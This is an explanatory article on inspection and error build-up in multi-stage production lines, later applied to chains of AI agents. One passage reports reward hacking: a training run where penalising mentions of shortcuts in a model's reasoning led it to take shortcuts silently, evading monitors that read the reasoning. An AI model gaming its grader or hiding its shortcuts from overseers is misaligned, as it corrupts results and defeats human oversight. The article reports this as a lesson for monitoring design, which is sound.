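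Second checks are more worthwhile when each one covers more stages. If the line has checks only after stages 3 and 6, adding a second check at each point is worthwhile once an escape costs more than about 320. This assumes that a check covering three stages still misses only 20% of faulty units, which may be optimistic.

### When both checks miss the same faults

Multiplying miss rates is common. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate*, for example, calculates that three inspections that each find 85% of defects will together find 99.7%. That is true only if the errors are independent, meaning that each inspection is as likely to find a defect the earlier ones missed as any other defect.

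The next table shows what happens on the example line if the second check tends to miss the same faults as the first. Each check still misses 20% of faulty units overall, and their false rejects remain independent.

| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Finished units that are faulty | Cost without escapes | Escape cost above which the second check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
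| 20% (independent) | 1.4% | 125.7 | 670 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 125.2 | 1,120 |
| 100% | 6.7% | 124.5 | Never |

In the last case, the second check raises the share of faulty units slightly above the 6.4% left by a single check. It catches no faults that the first check missed, but it still rejects good units, which then repeat the stage and may develop a fault that both checks miss.

Two inspectors who work separately can still miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone to see. Suppose each inspector has a 90% chance of finding any fault in an easy group, which makes up seven-eighths of the total, and a 10% chance of finding any of the rest. Each inspector misses 20% overall, as before. But two of them together miss 11% (0.875 × 0.01 + 0.125 × 0.81), nearly three times the 4% we get by multiplying their overall miss rates. The second inspector would find only 45% of the faults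 that the first missed.

### How accurate human inspectors are

Those detection rates are within the range researchers have measured. For *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See tested 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry on eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, not much better than the 80% See gives as the industry average. They also rejected 35% of the acceptable parts.

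*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) describes an experiment in which people inspected small foil tabs for defects. The slides were written while the experiment was still running. The plan called for inspectors with at least a year's experience, who had to reach 90% accuracy in training before they started. They took about a minute per tab. In the preliminary data, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some kinds of defect to 90% for others.

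Inspectors with these error rates would cost more than they save on the example line. With one after every stage, a unit would cost 134 before escapes and 155 with them, compared with 139.5 for a line with no checks. About 7.0% of finished units would be faulty, more than with the original checks, even though these inspectors miss fewer faults. False rejects cause these problems because they make a third of good units repeat each stage.

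Such a high false reject rate is unusual. See, Drury and colleagues report in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that inspectors typically err 20% to 30% of the time, and that misses are much more common than false rejects. The lowest error rate, about one in 1,000, applies mainly to very simple decisions. Too little time leads to misses, but giving inspectors more doesn't necessarily help, because too much leads to false rejects.

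An unclear standard can also produce false rejects. PharmTech (2010) describes inspectors who checked vials for spots without a fixed limit on what counted as a defect. After one of them mentioned finding more spots than usual, the others looked harder, and eventually they were rejecting more than 20% of the vials. Supervisors could not see some of the spots even when inspectors pointed them out.

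Choosing better inspectors is hard. See and colleagues describe studies of more than 1,000 airport security officers, whose ability to detect threats varied widely. The researchers tested the officers' eyesight, intelligence, spatial reasoning and visual search, but no test or combination of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy. A trial on the actual inspection task is probably a better guide.

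### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it is a particular problem in breast screening, where only three to five examinations in 1,000 show cancer. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes one countermeasure used at airports, where the X-ray system adds fake threats to some images so that screeners see threats more often.

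This is another reason to doubt that a second check will be as accurate as the first. On the example line, 5% of the units that reach the first check are faulty, compared with only 1.1% of those that pass. A second inspector who saw only the passed units would be looking for faults more than four times as rare.

It also means a factory can't assume its inspectors will stay as accurate when its stages improve. See and colleagues say that human detection becomes ineffective when only one unit in a million is defective. At that rate, factories instead watch for signs that the process has shifted, such as a change in an average measurement.

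### Whether inspectors rely on one another

Deming argued that a series of inspections is a poor filter because each inspector can count on another to catch the fault. *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (2012), on Michel Baudin's blog, adds that this is a problem with people, and that properly calibrated automatic test equipment gives consistent results. In *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005), the economist Lian Cheng presents a model in which adding people can make a system less reliable, because each has an incentive to leave the effort to the others.

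*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) provides the best support for Deming. In its two experiments, people watched an automated system for failures while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner who shared the monitoring. Partners who expected only the team's result to count each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together did no better than one person. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance each did about as well as people working alone, and together they did better than one person.

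A 25% drop does not by itself explain the lost advantage. If the partners' errors were independent, the drop would cancel the benefit of a second person only if someone working alone found about 89% of failures. Below that level, either the partners also tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect the remaining benefit.

Those partners worked at the same time, whereas factory inspections usually follow one another. Cymek tested sequential inspection with simulated mammograms, in which people searched for the letter E hidden in visual noise. Each person examined 320 images, a tenth of which contained a target. In the first experiment, nobody could see a partner's findings. People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71%. Two people working independently, each finding 40%, would together have found 64%, so there was no sign of reduced effort.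 Pairs raised more false alarms, but only three per 320 images.

In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspector but that Cymek had scripted. The marks showed every target in the first 240 images and none of the nine targets in the last 80.

| | Working alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
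| Share found of the last nine targets | 36% | 44% | 34% |
| False alarms per person | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Second inspectors spent less time than first inspectors and raised far fewer false alarms, but the differences in targets found could easily be due to chance. Pairs found 67% of the last nine targets. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because neither person saw the other's marks on those images, and Cymek combined what the two had found separately.

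An experiment with a robot showed more clearly that relying on an earlier check can make inspectors miss defects. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Some students worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked about 95% of them correctly but missed five near the end. The students who worked after it found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for those working alone, so they missed 34% instead of 16%. Both groups searched almost the entire surface of the boards, so the students who followed the robot probably missed more because they looked less attentively.

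How carefully a second inspector checks also depends on how good the first seems to be. Cymek describes a study of document checking in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader was highly reliable, but not if the first was less reliable. In a study of ultrasonic images of a copper part, the first inspector found only 66% of the flaws, and second inspectors did equally well whether or not they were told to expect a highly experienced colleague. People therefore seem to relax mostly when the first check leaves little to find. That limits the harm while the first check is working, but more defects could get through if a normally reliable first check suddenly fails.

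Evidence from real medical screening is mixed. Cymek cites studies in which a second radiologist slightly increased the number of cancers found, one in which the second radiologist made no difference, and one in which many false alarms outweighed the extra detections. Hiding the first radiologist's findings from the second led to marginally more detections and slightly more false alarms.

Together, the experiments support a weaker version of Deming's argument. A second inspector usually adds something, but often less than multiplication predicts. A factory can reduce the loss by hiding the first result and giving each inspector individual feedback.

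Second opinions on doubtful cases alone can't recover the loss. See's inspectors also rated their confidence in each decision, and other inspectors then re-examined 40 tabs that had received low or medium ratings. The early data looked promising, but See concluded from the final analysis that this was neither effective nor efficient. Such a review can't catch faults that the first inspector confidently passed.

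### Placing checks that make mistakes

Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, modelled a production line with imperfect inspectors and looked for the inspection plan with the lowest cost per good unit accepted by the customer. Under certain conditions, the inspectors' error rates significantly affected the number and positions of inspection stations in that plan, as well as its cost, but it made little difference whether an inspector's performance was steady or erratic.

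The second finding makes sense because the number of escapes is nearly proportional to the miss rate. If the checks on the example line alternated between missing 10% and 30% of faulty units, 6.4% of finished units would be faulty, the same as with a constant 20%. Variation in the miss rate matters more when two inspectors check the same work and their miss rates rise at the same time.

The next table compares evenly spaced plans for the example line, with one check at each point.

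| Checks after stage | Finished units that are faulty | Cost without escapes | Cost with escapes at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.1% | 85.2 | 106.3 |
| 3 and 6 | 6.7% | 80.7 | 100.6 |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 6.5% | 82.1 | 101.7 |
| Every stage | 6.4% | 92.1 | 111.2 |

Checks after stages 3 and 6 are still best, as they were with perfect checks. Adding more checking points mainly saves rework and hardly reduces escapes, because every fault still gets only one inspection. To reduce escapes, the factory needs more accurate checks or a second inspection of the same work.

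Ballou and Pazer suggest using their model to compare the cost of improving inspection stations with the cost of adding more. In the plan with two checks, halving the miss rate to 10% would reduce the total cost from 100.6 to 92.3 if the check still cost 4. The more accurate check would be worth using at any price up to about 7.45.

Realistic versions of the problem take more computing power. *Location and sequencing of imperfect inspection operations in serial multi-stage production systems* (1991) chooses the positions and order of inspections when production, inspection and repair can all go wrong. It uses branch and bound, which saves computation by discarding groups of plans that can't beat the best one found so far. *Planning quality inspection operations in multistage manufacturing systems with inspection errors* (1998) presents three approximate methods that came close to the best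 plan with much less calculation than trying every plan.

### Measuring a check with known defects

All these calculations need a miss rate and a false reject rate. The miss rate can't be calculated from ordinary production records, because they count a unit with a missed fault as good.

One way to measure an inspector's accuracy is to inspect the accepted units again. A Lean Journey gives a formula from the quality expert Joseph Juran, which divides the number of real defects the inspector found by that number plus the defects the second inspection finds. If an inspector rejects 45 units, five of which turn out to be good, and the second inspection finds another ten defects, the inspector's accuracy is 40/50, or 80%. But the second inspection can miss defects too. If it finds only 80% of those that remain, the first inspector missed 12.5, and the true accuracy is 76%.

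Another option is to compare the results of two inspectors who examine the same units separately. If they find A and B faults, with C in common, and their errors are independent, the total number of faults is about A × B/C. Plus Magazine's *Independence Day* (2003) derives this formula for two examiners looking for typing errors in a thesis. The formula can badly underestimate the total when some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 1,000 faults, with the earlier mix of easy and hard ones. Each inspector finds 800, and 710 of these are the same, so the formula gives an estimate of 901. The inspectors have found 890 between them, which implies that they missed 11 faults when they actually missed 110.

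Seeding avoids this problem by using units whose condition the factory already knows:

1. Collect units with known defects, in about the same mix as the stage normally produces, and a set of units known to be good.
2. Mix them into normal work without telling the inspectors which they are.
3. Divide the seeded faulty units that the check accepts by all the seeded faulty units to get the miss rate. Divide the seeded good units that it rejects by all the seeded good units to get the false reject rate.
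4. Remove every seeded unit afterwards and count them, so that the test doesn't cause an escape.

The test needs a fairly large number of defects. If a check misses five out of 25, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 39%. With 20 misses out of 100, the range narrows to between 13% and 29%. An average can also hide a type of defect that the check almost never finds, so it helps to record the results for each type separately.

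Seeding too many defects can make a test overstate how well inspectors perform, because people find a larger share of faults when faults are common. If 1% of units are normally faulty, adding 100 defects to a batch of 1,000 makes the task much easier. Spreading them over 10,000 units would only double the usual rate, but the test would take ten times as long.

The results also let the factory correct its yield records. If R is the share of units that the check rejects, the true stage error is

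e = (R − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

On the example line, the check rejects 8.75% of units, so the stage error e is (0.0875 − 0.05)/0.75, or 5%. The estimate is sensitive to the false reject rate. If the engineer thought that rate was 4% instead of 5%, the formula would give an e of 6.25%.

The factory can measure what a second check adds by sending the same seeded units through both checks and counting the defects that both miss. If each check misses 20 out of 100 defects and their errors are independent, both should miss about four of the same defects. If they actually both miss 11, the second check catches only nine of the 20 defects that got past the first.

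## Using inspection results to prevent defects

A factory can also use a check's rejections to find the sources of its defects and produce fewer of them. Deming and Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer at Toyota, thought this should be the main purpose of inspection. Deming argued in *Out of the Crisis* that inspection comes too late, because the unit is already good or bad by then. Hunter notes in *Inspection is too late* that Deming credited this idea to Harold Dodge, a pioneer of sampling. Hunter adds that inspection data are still useful for noticing when a process has gone out of control and for judging whether an attempted improvement has worked.

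### Sorting, feedback and source inspection

Grout and Downs's *A Brief Tutorial* describes Shingo's three kinds of inspection. Judgment inspection sorts good units from bad ones, which is all the checks on the example line have done so far. Informative inspection reports the result to the stage that made the unit, so workers there can correct the process. Source inspection checks conditions before work starts, to prevent defects.

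Grout and Downs give an example of source inspection from General Motors, where a machine welded nuts onto sheet-metal panels. The machine fed the nuts in underneath the panel, where the operator couldn't see them, and it ran even if the feed jammed. Sometimes nobody noticed a missing nut until the car body was welded together and a worker tried to bolt a part to it. Engineers ran an insulated wire through the electrode that held the nut, so that the machine ran only when a nut completed the circuit.

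Informative inspection is more useful the sooner its result gets back to the stage that caused the defect. Suppose 50 units wait between each pair of stages on the example line, and stage 1 starts to fail. If the only check is at the end, stage 1 will have processed about 250 more units before the first faulty one reaches the check. A check directly after stage 1, with no queue in front of it, would catch the fault almost immediately. Shingo therefore wanted each stage to inspect the previous stage's work or, better, its own, using simple devices that made faults obvious.

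Boeing credits a similar change with reducing defects in 737 fuselage assembly. According to Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality*, these defects fell by an average of 40% from their 2025 level after the company added inspection points where the work takes place. The company also introduced a customer approval process, so the inspections may not account for the whole drop.

### Control charts

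A control chart plots a result from the process over time, such as the daily defect rate, with limits that show how much variation to expect from chance. The limits are usually three standard deviations above and below the average. If stage 1 of the example line makes 1,000 units a day and 5% are faulty, the average is 50 faulty units a day and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.9. The limits are about 29 and 71 faulty units, so there is reason to look for a special cause on a day with 80 but not on a day with 60.

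Small changes take longer to show up. If the defect rate rose to 8%, the chart would probably signal it on the first day, but a rise to 6% would take nearly two weeks to detect on average.

Control limits also explain why Baudin treats a single faulty part as a warning when a supplier averages three in a million. A daily delivery of 1,000 parts would contain 0.003 faulty parts on average, and the upper limit is 0.17, so even one faulty part exceeds it. If nothing had changed, a faulty part would still turn up in about one delivery in 333, which is close to the false-alarm rate of an ordinary control chart.

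Shingo objected that control charts let some defects through because they rely on occasional samples, and that they keep the defect rate steady instead of reducing it. He also thought factories acted on the results too slowly. Grout and Downs reply that the response can be slow with any method if managers and workers are unwilling to act on what they find. They conclude that control charts work better than Shingo's methods when defects come from variation in a measurement, while his devices are good at catching omissions.

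### Mistake-proofing devices

A mistake-proofing device, or *poka-yoke*, either prevents a mistake or makes it obvious. In one of Shingo's examples, a worker assembled a switch with two push buttons and sometimes forgot to put a spring under one of them. To fix this, the worker put two springs in a small dish before starting each switch. A spring left in the dish meant the switch was missing one.

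Baudin (2014) notes that the dish adds a step that a new or substitute operator is likely to skip when the line is moving fast. Baudin prefers devices that add no work, and suggests a feeler over the assembly line that only a switch with both springs would be tall enough to touch.

Shingo's *Zero Quality Control* describes 112 of these devices, most costing less than $100. On the example line with checks after stages 3 and 6, halving one stage's defect rate saves about 1.0 per unit. If the line's costs are in dollars, a $100 device that did this without adding work would pay for itself after about 100 units.

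### Stopping the line

Some factories stop the whole line when a fault appears and restart it once someone has dealt with the cause. Stopping keeps the line from making more faulty units and makes the cause easier to find, because it arose recently.

Oman Observer reports in *Boeing tackles quality with a 'war on defects'* that Boeing kept the Alaska Airlines 737 moving to stay on schedule instead of stopping to repair its damaged rivets. By the time workers opened the door plug for the repair, the aircraft was near the end of the line, so fewer of the normal inspections remained.

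Stopping the line for every fault is practical only if faults are rare. At 100 units an hour, the six stages of the example line produce about 30 faults an hour. If each caused a one-minute stop, the line would lose a third of its output. The owner would do better to stop the line only when a control chart signals a change, at least until the stages produce fewer faults.

### Better stages or more checks

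Halving every stage's defect rate in the example line, from 5% to 2.5%, would raise the rolled throughput yield from 73.5% to 85.9%. The next table compares the saving per unit from this change with the saving from adding one more perfect check in the best available position. The figures include the cost of running the check but not the cost of improving the stages.

| Existing checks | Saving from another check | Saving from halving every defect rate |
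|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 37.2 |
| After stage 6 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| After stages 3 and 6 | None (it adds 1.7 to the cost) | 5.9 |

The first check is worth more than halving the defect rates because it stops every defect from escaping. Once that check is in place, improving the stages is worth more than adding another check. With two checks in place, spending 60,000 to halve the defect rates would pay for itself after about 10,000 units.

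Imperfect inspections strengthen the case for reducing defects at each stage. With the previous section's imperfect inspections after stages 3 and 6, halving the defect rates cuts the total cost per unit from 100.6 to 85.7 and the share of finished units that are faulty from 6.7% to 3.2%. Adding a second inspection at both points would cost slightly more than it saved.

Some real improvements are larger than this. *An application of Six Sigma methodology for improving the first pass yield* (Gijo, Antony and colleagues, 2014) describes a high-precision grinding process at an automotive company in India. The project reduced problems with tolerances, the permitted variation in a part's dimensions, and raised first-pass yield from 85% to over 99%. It saved the company $70,000, not counting the benefit to customers of better quality. If the company had been regrinding every rejected part, with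 the same chance of success each time, the grinding work per good part would have fallen by about 14%. However, this is a single published success, and companies have less reason to write up projects that fail.

### Defects that cost too much to prevent

Bob Pease, an engineer at the chipmaker National Semiconductor, disagreed with Deming about testing. In Electronic Design's *What's All This Quality Stuff, Anyhow?* (1994), Pease wrote that 80% to 93% of the company's amplifier chips typically passed their first test. Another 1% to 3% failed after assembly. Yet about 99.9996% of the four-amplifier packages that customers received were good. Pease credited the tests for this and said that better tests had made the company's amplifiers 100 to 200 times better than they had been ten years earlier.

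Raising the yield to 100% would have required wider spacing and special coatings, and Pease expected this to leave fewer good chips per wafer. Suppose a wafer holds 1,000 chips with a 90% yield, which gives 900 good ones. If a safer design has a 99% yield but only 850 chips fit on the wafer, it gives about 842. The safer design makes each good chip more expensive unless testing costs fall enough to compensate. For large processors, Pease thought yields of 10% to 40% could be perfectly reasonable.

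Michel Baudin's blog points out that Deming had already made an exception for integrated circuits in *Out of the Crisis*, so he and Pease disagreed less than Pease realised. The blog gives lead shot as an older example. Manufacturers pour molten lead through a sieve, roll the solidified drops down chutes to pick out the round ones, and remelt the rest. Pease also agreed that rebuilding an engine or a transmission because of random faults was a terrible way to do business, and he used test results to trace the causes of low yield.

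Pease also argued that a test protects against a process that suddenly gets worse. Managers sometimes proposed dropping a test that rejected only about one part in a million. Melodie McClenon, a test engineering manager at the company, fought to keep such tests. Pease agreed, because a test that took a few milliseconds could also stop a disastrous batch on the one day in 1,000 when something went wrong.

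### Thinning out a check

As stages improve, checks find fewer faults and eventually cost more than they save. On the example line with perfect checks, the check after stage 3 is no longer worth its cost once every stage's first-pass yield exceeds 98%. The final check keeps defects from escaping, so it is worth keeping until the stages reach about 99.7%. Both thresholds follow from Deming's cost rule, with rework included.

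Those thresholds assume that yields stay constant. Suppose every stage normally has a yield of 99.9%, but on an occasional bad day one stage's yield drops to 50%. The final check adds 2.6 to the cost of each unit on a normal day and saves 82 per unit on a bad day, so checking every unit is worthwhile if more than about one day in 33 is bad.

Inspecting a sample is a cheaper way to protect against bad days. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan that Dodge devised for continuous production:

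1. Inspect every unit until a set number in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a set fraction of units.
3. If one of these is faulty, go back to inspecting every unit.

If the example line required 100 good units in a row before switching to sampling one in 20, it would inspect about 9% of its units on normal days. On a bad day, the inspector would find a faulty unit after about 40 units on average, and by then about 19 other faulty units would have escaped. This plan costs less than no final check if more than about one day in 350 is bad.

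The US defence standard *MIL-STD-1916, Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* treats sampling as redundant when good design and process control are already working. Under the standard, contractors using a plan like Dodge's may reduce inspection only if all units have the same configuration and conditions are stable. They must resume full inspection if a sampled unit is faulty, conditions change, or production stops for more than three operating days. After a critical defect, they must also inspect everything made since the last good unit.

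When repeated faults have led to tightened inspection, *MIL-STD-1916* requires the contractor to correct the cause before inspection is relaxed. If the product comes in lots, five in a row must also pass. If continuing faults prolong full inspection, the standard lets the government stop accepting the product until the contractor has removed the causes.

### When workers learn to satisfy the check

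If low defect counts justify removing a check, people who want to remove it have a reason to underreport defects. In 2019, Boeing planned to cut about 900 quality inspector jobs and told the machinists' union that it would eliminate thousands of checks, according to The Herald's *Boeing revamps quality control*. One reason it gave was that better tools made some inspections redundant. Boeing said it would remove checks only from "stable" processes, where inspectors found few defects, and would keep them for critical safety operations. Some inspectors and their union suggested to The Herald that Boeing might be artificially lowering the number of reported defects so that more processes would count as stable.

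Inspections later missed gaps in the fuselage of the 787. By May 2021, the union had helped restore inspections on thousands of holes that had to fit tightly, according to IAMAW's *IAM District 751 Sees Critical Inspections Reinstated at Boeing* (2021). In The Columbian's *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work*, Boeing denied cutting the 900 jobs and said it had reinstated every check it removed under the plan.

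Under-reporting can change the decision about whether to inspect. If inspectors on the example line recorded only 20 of every 50 faulty units, each stage would seem to have a first-pass yield of 98%. The check after stage 3 would then look barely worth its cost, although it actually saves 7.8 per unit.

AI developers face a similar problem, because they train models with feedback. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some models learn shortcuts that raise the score without doing the task properly, a problem called reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can read it to look for these shortcuts.

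*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The miss rate of a check that relied only on the reasoning would have more than tripled.

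Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), found that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell. The model was probably taking more shortcuts overall, but anyone watching only the reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The run with the penalty was small and did not contribute to any production model.

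Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A factory can apply the same principle by having an independent inspector re-inspect a random sample of accepted units and keeping the results out of performance targets. If the check rejects fewer units but the re-inspection finds more faults, workers have probably learned to satisfy the check.

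## Measuring error build-up in a chain of AI workers

The example line can also stand for a chain of six AI workers, each with a step error of 5%. Multiplying the six success rates gives a predicted 73.5% of jobs done correctly, the same as for the factory. Real chains have done much better and much worse than such predictions, so an engineer needs to measure the step errors and the final result separately.

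### Estimating step error

1. Decide what counts as a stage and what counts as a fault before looking at any results.
2. Log every attempt at each stage, including retries and any corrections a worker makes to the output it receives.
3. Give each worker inputs known to be correct, and divide the number of wrong first attempts by the number of jobs. This is the step error.
4. Subtract each step error from one and multiply the results to predict how often the chain succeeds.
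5. Run the whole chain on the same kinds of jobs and compare.

A stage can be one model call or an agent's whole task, as long as someone can save and grade its output separately. The handoff is usually the most convenient boundary. The program that controls the workers can also cause faults. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched 58 failed runs of a system in which a lead agent directs four others. In 26 of them, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the controlling program then gave a final answer that no agent had written. Human labellers had blamed a different agent for most of these failures.

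Retries hide first-pass failures, just as rework does in a factory. They also don't improve the accuracy of the results that a check accepts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* for a worker that retries from the same starting point until a check accepts its result, provided that rejected attempts don't affect later ones. With the imperfect checks used earlier for the factory line, 1.1% of the results accepted at each stage are wrong, whether the limit is one attempt or ten. A higher limit only makes the worker less likely to run out of attempts.

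The log should therefore give two error rates for each stage. The rate for first attempts determines the rolled throughput yield and the cost of rework. If the chain has checks, the rate for accepted results predicts how many finished jobs are right.

Testing a step on correct inputs keeps inherited faults out of its error rate, but clean test inputs may be easier than real ones. *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, a 2026 paper that separates the stages at which an agent's memory fails, also uses clean inputs and treats the resulting error rate as a lower bound on the rate in real use.

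The alternative is to take complete runs and, at each stage, count only the jobs that were right up to that point. This keeps the real working conditions, but someone has to find the first fault in every failed run. Using a model for this is risky when runs are long. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), model judges were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at locating the first error in the longest quarter of runs.

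Small samples make the prediction imprecise. With 200 jobs per stage and 10 errors at each, the predicted success rate of the example chain is 73.5%, but chance alone could put the prediction anywhere from about 68% to 79%. An observed success rate of 70% would therefore not be evidence against multiplying the stages' success rates.

### Predictions and results

*Planner-as-Router* (2026) divides a chain's actual failure rate by the predicted rate. A ratio above 1 means the chain fails more often than predicted from its stages.

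| Chain | Predicted success | Actual success | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Planner-as-Router*, frontier models only | 43.1% | 27.8% | 1.27 |
| *Planner-as-Router*, with cheaper models mixed in | 77.5% | 25.0% | 3.33 |
| *APIFlow-Bench*, 20 subtasks | 41% | 74% | 0.44 |

The first two rows come from a small pilot with a known confound, so they are weak evidence. The third row comes from far more data. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of requests to simulated web services, where an agent might have to renew an expired password token before it can fetch a reading.

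The grader for that chain checked the final answer, the final state of the system, and only those earlier results that later work depended on. The median successful run made 14 requests to complete 20 nominal subtasks, so agents could evidently reach the goal without doing every subtask separately. Multiplying all 20 success rates counts chances to fail that the agents may never have faced, so the chain's good result doesn't show that they are unusually good at recovering from errors.

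Most failures also came at the end. In 77% of failed runs, the agent left the system in the right state and failed only when delivering the answer. An engineer who defined a fault as a wrong system state would have counted most of the failed runs as successes. The prediction can also be close. A chain described in the next section had a forecast success rate of 45% and a measured rate of 51%.

### Constant failure rates and METR's task data

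The largest body of evidence on how success falls as tasks get longer comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time, measuring length by how long a person needs to do the task.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of this human time. If h is the length at which it succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

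0.5^(t/h)

If a task consists of many small steps and failing any one of them ruins it, the steps' success rates multiply, so doubling the task's length squares the agent's success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

The formula also predicts that an agent's success rate reaches 80% on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% length was generally between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% length, so agents failed on short tasks somewhat more often than a constant rate would imply.

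In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-failure-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. New fits to METR's data had used a Weibull curve, in which the probability of success on a task of length t is e^(−(t/s)^k). The parameter s sets the time scale, and k is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls during the task. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6.

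The choice of curve greatly changes the estimated task length at high reliability. For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, a constant rate implies 99% success on tasks of about 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies it only on tasks of about 3 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% length about twenty times longer. Ord concludes that nobody yet knows which curve is right.

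### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The failure rate per step can fall across a set of tasks even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works through any one of them. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step in half the tasks and a 9% chance in the other half. About 65% of tasks would succeed over 10 steps and 48% over 20. If the failure rate were constant across the whole set, only 42% would succeed over 20 steps. The rate falls because the hard tasks mostly fail early, as defect-prone units did on the factory line, which leaves mostly easy ones.

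*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that when METR's curves have this shape, they can't distinguish these explanations. A curve that suggests a falling rate is equally consistent with a constant or even rising rate within each task.

Running each job twice provides the missing information. In the example, two runs of the same 10-step job both succeed 48% of the time, which is also the success rate of a single 20-step run. The two rates are equal if each job has its own constant failure rate per step, the 10-step and 20-step jobs have the same mix of difficulty, and the runs are independent. If the failure rate rises within a job, two 10-step successes are more common than one 20-step success.

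When Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate. The rate appeared to rise for all five leading models in the first of METR's two data releases. The second release gave mixed results, and the effect disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks whose length came from timing people.

An engineer can correct for this by grouping jobs by difficulty, multiplying the stage yields within each group, and then averaging the results. Over six stages, this gives a success rate of 75.5% for the mix of easy and hard jobs above, compared with 73.5% from multiplying the average yields. Over 20 stages, the figures are 48% and 36%, so the correction matters mainly for long chains.

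### Steps that get harder in longer chains

Multiplying also assumes that a step is as easy in a long chain as in a short one. Zhao tested this with arithmetic problems in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. The model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 problems eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions, but the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long ones. Its average error rate over those steps was therefore about 0.6% per step in the short runs and 1.4% in the long ones.

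A follow-up experiment traced most of the effect to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half. When Qwen3-8B started afresh at step 25 with the correct value, its error rate returned to about the level of the short task. A worker that receives only a short, correct handoff may therefore do better than one that receives the whole history. Because input length can affect the error rate, an engineer should measure step error with inputs as long as those the worker will get in use.

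A model's own mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as words arrived one at a time. They graded each update separately, so an earlier mistake in the total didn't count against the model.

To isolate the effect of past mistakes, the researchers edited the conversation to make a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate in long conversations, but their own errors still affected them. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected, even when every previous answer was wrong.

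Such an effect lowers the chain's success rate only if the job can still succeed after its first fault. Even when the first fault has already ruined the job, later errors make repair harder and add to the total defect count. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) looked for links between errors by correcting an early error in a recorded run and letting the agent continue reasoning from there with the same tool outputs. For some pairs of error types, correcting the first made the second less common.

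The newer evidence on self-inflicted errors comes from small models. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records without reasoning. When Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's previous answers, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps every time. A controlling program can supply such reminders if it stores the values itself.

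Frontier models from late 2026 still do worse on longer jobs. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can build working 3D simulations in code. At 13 steps, scores for GPT-6 Astra and for Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code fell to about a fifth of their short-task level. GPT-6 Astra running in the Codex command-line tool declined the least, so the software around the model also matters. The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of past mistakes from that of harder jobs, so it is still unclear whether past mistakes affect the strongest current models. They didn't appear to affect the reasoning models of 2025.

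### A formula for inherited faults

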